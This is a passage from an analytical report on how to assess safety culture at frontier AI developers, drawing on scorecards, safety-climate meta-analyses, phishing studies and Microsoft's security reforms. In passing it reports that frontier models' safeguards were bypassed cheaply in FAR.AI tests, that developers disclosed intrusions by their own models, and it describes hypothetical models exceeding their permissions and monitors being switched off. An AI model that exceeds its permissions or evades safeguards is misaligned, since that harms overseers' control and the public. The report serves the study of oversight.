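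When asked what held them back, 59% of respondents chose gaps in knowledge and training, 48% chose limited budgets or staff, and only 14% chose a lack of support from executives. This suggests that many companies would do more if they knew how, but the respondents were business leaders, who may be reluctant to blame themselves.

General security surveys are less encouraging. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, 27% of businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, down from 38% in 2021. Only 14% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Most of these businesses don't build AI, but many buy software that contains it. A clinic that never asks its suppliers about security is unlikely to find out that its note-writing tool sends patient records to a frontier developer's model, or what happens to the records after that.

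### Problems with the scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers each decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or were split between a B and a D. Small differences can also change a company's overall grade. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI from a C to a B, its overall score would rise by 0.04, enough to move its overall grade from a C to a C+.

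Yes-or-no questions reduce discretion but don't remove it. In the White House study, two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had answered at random. They settled the rest by discussion. Much of the difficulty came from the promises themselves, such as a commitment to "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

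The Future of Life Institute's own views also affect what its index measures. The institute says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Some reviewers hold similar views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, called the lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published by the institute.

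These views could easily lower everyone's grades, but they don't explain the order of the companies very well. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three scorecards, which have different authors and methods. The lower rankings depend more on the method. Meta scored 21% to Google DeepMind's 20% in the framework study, but finished well behind it in the index.

All three scorecards are biased toward companies that publish more, so a careful company that publishes little can look worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its approach may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe, and that it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights.

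Direct tests avoid this problem and can give a different picture. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports testing four frontier models under identical conditions to measure what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300.

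Google DeepMind received the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a buyer who relied on that grade would have missed a large difference in how well the companies' safeguards worked. However, FAR.AI's test covers only one part of safety. FAR.AI has also tested models for OpenAI, which is a reason for another group to repeat the test, although that work wouldn't explain why Anthropic's model also did well.

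Mistral's complaint about the index is partly justified. Some indicators assume the developer controls the model after release. One measures whether the developer stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which a developer that publishes its weights can't do. Mistral told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls their setting requires. A large hospital with good engineers might do this better than a distant developer could.

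That objection might explain a low grade for current harms, but it doesn't explain an F for governance. A company that publishes its weights can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and name the person who can stop a release. It can also test its models carefully, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Mistral promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 and still hadn't published one when the institute graded it.

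There is particularly little evidence on Chinese developers. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey and haven't published safety frameworks, so Stelling and colleagues had nothing to score. Z.ai answered the survey but has no framework either. Chinese law requires companies to register algorithms with the government, assess the security of AI services before launch and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 5% of turnover for some violations. Companies may therefore do a lot of testing that only officials see.

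The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American practices. According to the summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the catastrophic risks that American developers track in their frameworks. The F grades for risk assessment mean that outsiders have seen very little testing for those risks, and readers can't tell from the grades whether the companies test for them privately.

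### The evidence for each practice

The table ranks practices by how strong the evidence is that at least some frontier developers follow them, starting with the strongest. A practice near the top may still be rare, because strong evidence can come from a single company. For example, a company's behaviour in a crisis is better evidence than a dozen promises, but it covers only that company.

| Practice | Best evidence that developers follow it | How widespread it appears to be |
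|---|---|---|
| Stopping work on safety grounds | Behaviour under pressure: OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests | Two companies have done it publicly; the four leading American developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own |
| Investigating and disclosing incidents | Behaviour under pressure: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models | Three companies, with very different amounts of detail |
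| Safeguards against misuse | Outside inspection: FAR.AI tested four developers' models under the same conditions | Two of the four models held |
| Outside testing before release | Survey answers, supported by some testers' published reports | Four of the five companies that answered |
| Channels for staff concerns | Published policies and survey answers, with several disputed cases | Two of nine companies publish a full whistleblower policy |
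| Setting risk thresholds in advance | Published policies | Twelve companies have frameworks, but most of the thresholds are vague |
| Protecting model weights | Published policies, usually with little detail | Five of sixteen companies had described any measures by the end of 2024 |
| Internal audit of AI risks | Published policies | Five of twelve frameworks mention something similar, mostly in passing |
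| A shared belief that safety comes first | Promises and statements by leaders | Unknown, because none of the nine companies in the index has published a staff survey on it |

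## Does a stronger culture reduce accidents and breaches?

Workplaces where staff believe managers take safety seriously have fewer injuries on average. The link is modest, and injuries also change what staff believe. Most of the research covers places such as factories, building sites and hospitals rather than AI companies, and much less of it deals with deliberate attacks than with accidents.

### How researchers measure a culture

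Researchers usually start with a staff questionnaire on safety climate, which is how employees currently see their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. The questionnaire gives only a snapshot of culture, which also includes habits and assumptions that people may not notice.

*Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) quotes typical statements that staff rate in questionnaires. A general one is "Safety is given a high priority by management", and one for truck drivers is "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety". An AI developer could ask its staff whether their manager would delay a launch to investigate a worrying test result.

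Jiang and colleagues combined 120 samples covering 81,213 people. Questionnaires written for one industry predicted how safely people behaved better than general questionnaires did, but they had no clear advantage in predicting accidents and injuries. An AI company could sensibly use both, since general questions would let it compare itself with a hospital or an airline.

Badly chosen questions can distort survey results. Many questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is, and a builder on a skyscraper will call it dangerous even if the employer is very careful. Someone who tests AI models for hacking ability might answer the same way.

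Interviews and observation can fill some of the gaps. An interviewer can ask what happened the last time somebody objected to a release, and an observer can sit in on the next release meeting. Both take a lot of time, and people may behave better when someone is watching.

### Why more reports can be good news

Researchers can also count reported incidents, but the count depends on how willing staff are to report them. In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams had more recorded medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes.

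Suppose an AI company's models exceed their permissions 100 times in a year, but staff report only ten of these incidents because they fear blame. The company then improves its controls and stops punishing honest mistakes.

| | Incidents | Share that staff report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| After | 80 | 50% | 40 |

Incidents have fallen by a fifth, but reports have quadrupled. A director who sees only the reports will think the reforms have failed, and a manager whose bonus depends on a low count has a reason to discourage reporting.

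The company needs a second count of incidents that doesn't depend on staff reports. AI developers can record most of what their models do and search the records later, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. This gives them an advantage over building firms, for example, which have no comparable record of every near miss on a scaffold. If an AI developer's search finds 80 incidents and staff had reported 40 of them, its reporting rate is 50%.

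### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined the results of 90 studies of workplace safety and calculated correlations between safety climate and injuries. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, while -1 would mean that injuries always fell at a constant rate as climate improved.

The correlation between safety climate survey scores and injury rates was only -0.14 for individual workers, but -0.39 for whole groups, such as work teams or plants. If scores and injury rates both followed bell curves, about 37 of every 100 groups with a better-than-typical climate would still have more injuries than the typical group, compared with about 63 of every 100 groups with a worse-than-typical climate.

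The group result is probably more useful, because luck has a large effect on whether one person gets hurt in a given year. Christian and colleagues found a stronger group correlation when the injuries came from medical or official records (-0.42) than when workers reported their own (-0.21), though the second figure comes from only two samples. Unhappy workers who both criticise their employer and remember more accidents therefore don't seem to explain the group result.

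But only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time. In many of the others, researchers surveyed staff after the injuries. If a colleague loses a finger, the team may well give management a poor safety score afterwards, even if nothing about management has changed.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two directions.

| What researchers compared | Number of results | Correlation |
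|---|---|---|
| A group's safety climate and its later injuries | 11 | -0.24 |
| A group's injuries and its later safety climate | 10 | -0.29 |
| Management's commitment to safety, as staff saw it, and later injuries | 10 | -0.30 |
| Safety procedures, as staff saw them, and later injuries | 4 | +0.19 |

Safety climate predicts later injuries, but injuries predict later safety climate at least as well. Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could range from -0.65 to +0.18 depending on the workplace, so in some workplaces a good survey score may not predict fewer injuries.

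Management's commitment was the most consistent predictor. The positive figure for procedures comes from four small samples and could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that good procedures cause injuries. But it also doesn't support the idea that writing more procedures makes a company safer.

Even when a survey measures safety climate before the injuries occur, something else may explain the link between them. A profitable firm can afford both patient managers and newer machines, and the machines may prevent most of the injuries. Under-reporting, by contrast, can make the link look weaker than it is. A US government audit found that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries may go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment. If workers hide more injuries where the climate is bad, those workplaces look safer than they are.

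Later research hasn't settled whether a stronger culture causes better safety outcomes. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) covers 48 studies of measures meant to predict safety. All five studies of safety climate or culture found a favourable link. However, none of the 48 was a controlled experiment, and the reviewers judged 41 to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

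### Small injuries and big disasters

People who worry about AI mostly fear rare disasters, but most of these studies count common injuries, such as falls and cuts, and the results in the table above include many minor ones. Beus and colleagues had only two results, covering 50 groups, on whether climate predicted injuries that needed more than first aid, and the correlation was -0.08.

A company can be good at preventing small injuries and still have a disaster. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people after a tower was overfilled with flammable liquid. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were under control. Reminding people to hold the handrail can reduce injuries, but it doesn't prevent a tower from being overfilled. An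 AI developer could make the same mistake by taking a fall in rude chatbot answers as evidence that its training environment was secure.

### Does security culture prevent breaches?

Research on security culture usually measures what employees know, or whether they say they would follow the rules. It seldom follows companies to see which ones get hacked. Breaches are hard to count because many victims never notice or disclose them. Attackers also prefer valuable targets, so a bank may face more attempts than a bakery even if its employees are more careful.

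The evidence on particular habits is better. Researchers at the University of California San Diego sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system, and randomly assigned the employees to different kinds of training. Trained staff fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. A hospital that relied on this training would still have many employees clicking on malicious links.

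Training did even worse in a 15-month study by researchers at ETH Zurich, with more than 14,000 employees of a large company. Staff who got a short lesson after clicking on a fake email didn't become more resistant and may have become more vulnerable. But a button for reporting suspicious emails worked well. Employees kept using it throughout the study, and together they spotted new attacks quickly. Both studies measured how employees handled emails rather than breaches, but they suggest that a company gains more by making it easy to report suspected attacks than by teaching everyone to avoid mistakes.

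### Three objections to culture as an explanation

Dietterich recommends that AI developers adopt a list of good habits that high-reliability researchers drew from organisations that had avoided disaster. But even if 80% of safe organisations held regular drills, that would be weak evidence that drills prevent accidents, because just as many unsafe organisations might hold them. The aircraft carriers that researchers studied also had large crews, years of practice with the same equipment and no pressure to launch a product before a competitor, which may help explain their safety.

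A good safety record can also be due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how the American military controlled its nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear war, but he found a series of alarming near misses, and the organisations involved had sometimes hidden or explained away their mistakes.

The second objection, from Perrow, is that some accidents in complex systems are unavoidable. Kroll and colleagues point to a faulty update to a widely used security tool, which crashed computers around the world in 2024 and disrupted transport and financial markets. The meta-analyses can't refute Perrow, because a correlation of -0.24 is consistent with many accidents that good habits don't prevent. But he didn't claim that every accident is unavoidable, and OpenAI's staff had warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

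The third objection is that talk of culture can shift blame from design and incentives to workers. Kroll and colleagues recount that early factory owners blamed injuries on careless workers until engineers began designing machines that could not run without their guards in place. They expect a similar problem with AI in hospitals. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, people may blame the nurse who was supposed to check its advice, even if she had only 30 seconds to do it.

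One account of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse shows how little the word "culture" can explain. The bank's risk department ran a test and found that rising interest rates could seriously hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. "Bad culture" is a fair description of this, but another bank couldn't learn from it what to fix. Changing how the bank rewarded short-term profit might have helped, but teaching staff to notice problems wouldn't have, because they had already found this one.

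### Can a company install a better culture?

Kroll and colleagues argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and that it affects which actions people see as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one. They warn against treating culture as something a company can install.

The warning is right, but a company can still test specific practices, such as appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each decision. According to Kroll and colleagues, experiments on this practice have been disappointing because a devil's advocate has limited effect when others know the critic is only playing a part.

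Giving supervisors feedback on how often they talked about safety worked better. In an experiment published in 2002, the psychologist Dov Zohar had researchers regularly ask maintenance workers about recent conversations with their supervisors. Some supervisors received weekly feedback based on the answers, which their own managers also saw. Those supervisors began to discuss safety more, and their teams had fewer minor injuries and wore earplugs more often. The workers' safety climate scores improved as well, although Zohar hadn't asked anyone to adopt a new culture. The supervisors in the comparison group didn't change their behavior.

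This also partly answers the objection about blame, because the experiment targeted only managers, changing what they paid attention to. But the study was small, covered one site, and provides no direct evidence about major disasters.

Engineers who keep large websites running often deal with incentives more directly by setting an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. If a service may be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, its budget is about 43 minutes. Once the team has used up the budget, it stops launching features and works on reliability. Kroll and colleagues note that leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

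An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for models that exceed their permissions, and stop a training programme after a set number of cases. The limit for catastrophes would have to be zero. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to prevent outages, which customers notice at once, than to prevent a model from probing an internal network.

### Microsoft's attempt to change

In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, reported on a break-in at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had obtained a digital key that Microsoft made in 2016, and used it in 2023 to forge logins to customers' email. They got into the accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

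The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It had specific reasons:

- Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to an outage, and hadn't set up an automatic replacement.
- The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did.
- Microsoft published a theory of how the hackers got the key and waited months to correct it, although it had no evidence that the theory was right.

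Microsoft had already started a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and expanded it in May 2024. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Security became part of every employee's performance review, and it determined a third of the individual-performance portion of top executives' annual bonuses. By September 2024, Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the programme.

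The pay reform was fairly small. Nadella asked for a lower bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and received about $5.5 million less. His total pay, mostly in shares, still rose by 63% to $79.1 million. An executive paid this way has a much stronger reason to care about the share price than about the security part of a bonus.

Microsoft fixed some of the specific weaknesses. It moved its signing keys into more secure hardware and automated their replacement. It also deleted millions of unused customer environments. Russian hackers had entered through a forgotten test environment in November 2023, weeks after the reforms began, and read senior leaders' emails. In April 2025 the company reported that it had nearly completed five of its 28 security objectives and made significant progress on 11 more.

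The results were mixed. In July 2025, Microsoft released incomplete fixes for flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. Attackers got around the fixes and broke into servers at more than 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. The same month, an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's cloud accounts. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had used it.

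These cases are consistent with a company that has become faster at fixing problems but still ships serious ones. They can't show whether the reforms reduced breaches, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Counting published flaws doesn't help much either. In 2024 Microsoft began to publish serious cloud flaws that it had already fixed and that customers didn't need to act on, so greater openness raised its count.

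The board could have checked Microsoft's reforms later, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Most of what outsiders know about the reforms therefore comes from Microsoft.

### Which evidence applies to AI developers?

The finding about management's commitment probably transfers best, because it doesn't depend on what a company makes. Staff at an AI developer can see whether managers delay launches for safety reasons, just as factory workers can see whether managers stop the line. The value of easy reporting also seems likely to transfer, but the size of the correlations doesn't, because they describe injuries to workers rather than harm done by a product.

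Researchers couldn't repeat the meta-analyses by comparing frontier developers, because there are too few developers. A study needs about 135 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of -0.24 by the usual statistical standard, and the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine. Major accidents are also too rare for a count of them to be useful.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that research on controlling AI lacks the records of past failures, well-defined kinds of failure and stable systems that let aviation engineers set numerical targets. Work in this field is also rarely checked independently. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot sample cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim. The sample is very small, but claims that a practice makes AI safer would ordinarily appear in the same literature,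 so they may also go unchecked.

The speed of change is another difficulty. Beus and colleagues found that the longer researchers counted injuries after a survey, the less well the survey predicted them. An AI developer can release several models and rewrite its safety rules within a year, so a survey from January may be a poor guide to conditions in December. AI agents also do much of the work now, and staff questionnaires don't measure how they behave.

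These problems are smaller inside a company. A large developer has dozens of teams, and near misses are common enough to count. It could survey each team every quarter, then search its logs for cases where models exceeded their permissions, staff switched off a monitor or an alert went unanswered for hours. It could also repeat Zohar's experiment by giving weekly feedback to the managers of a randomly chosen half of its research teams and comparing the two halves after six months.

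An outsider would need to see the logs and survey answers to trust the result. The assessors now working inside OpenAI have some of the necessary access, though their current assignments are mostly about how models behave.
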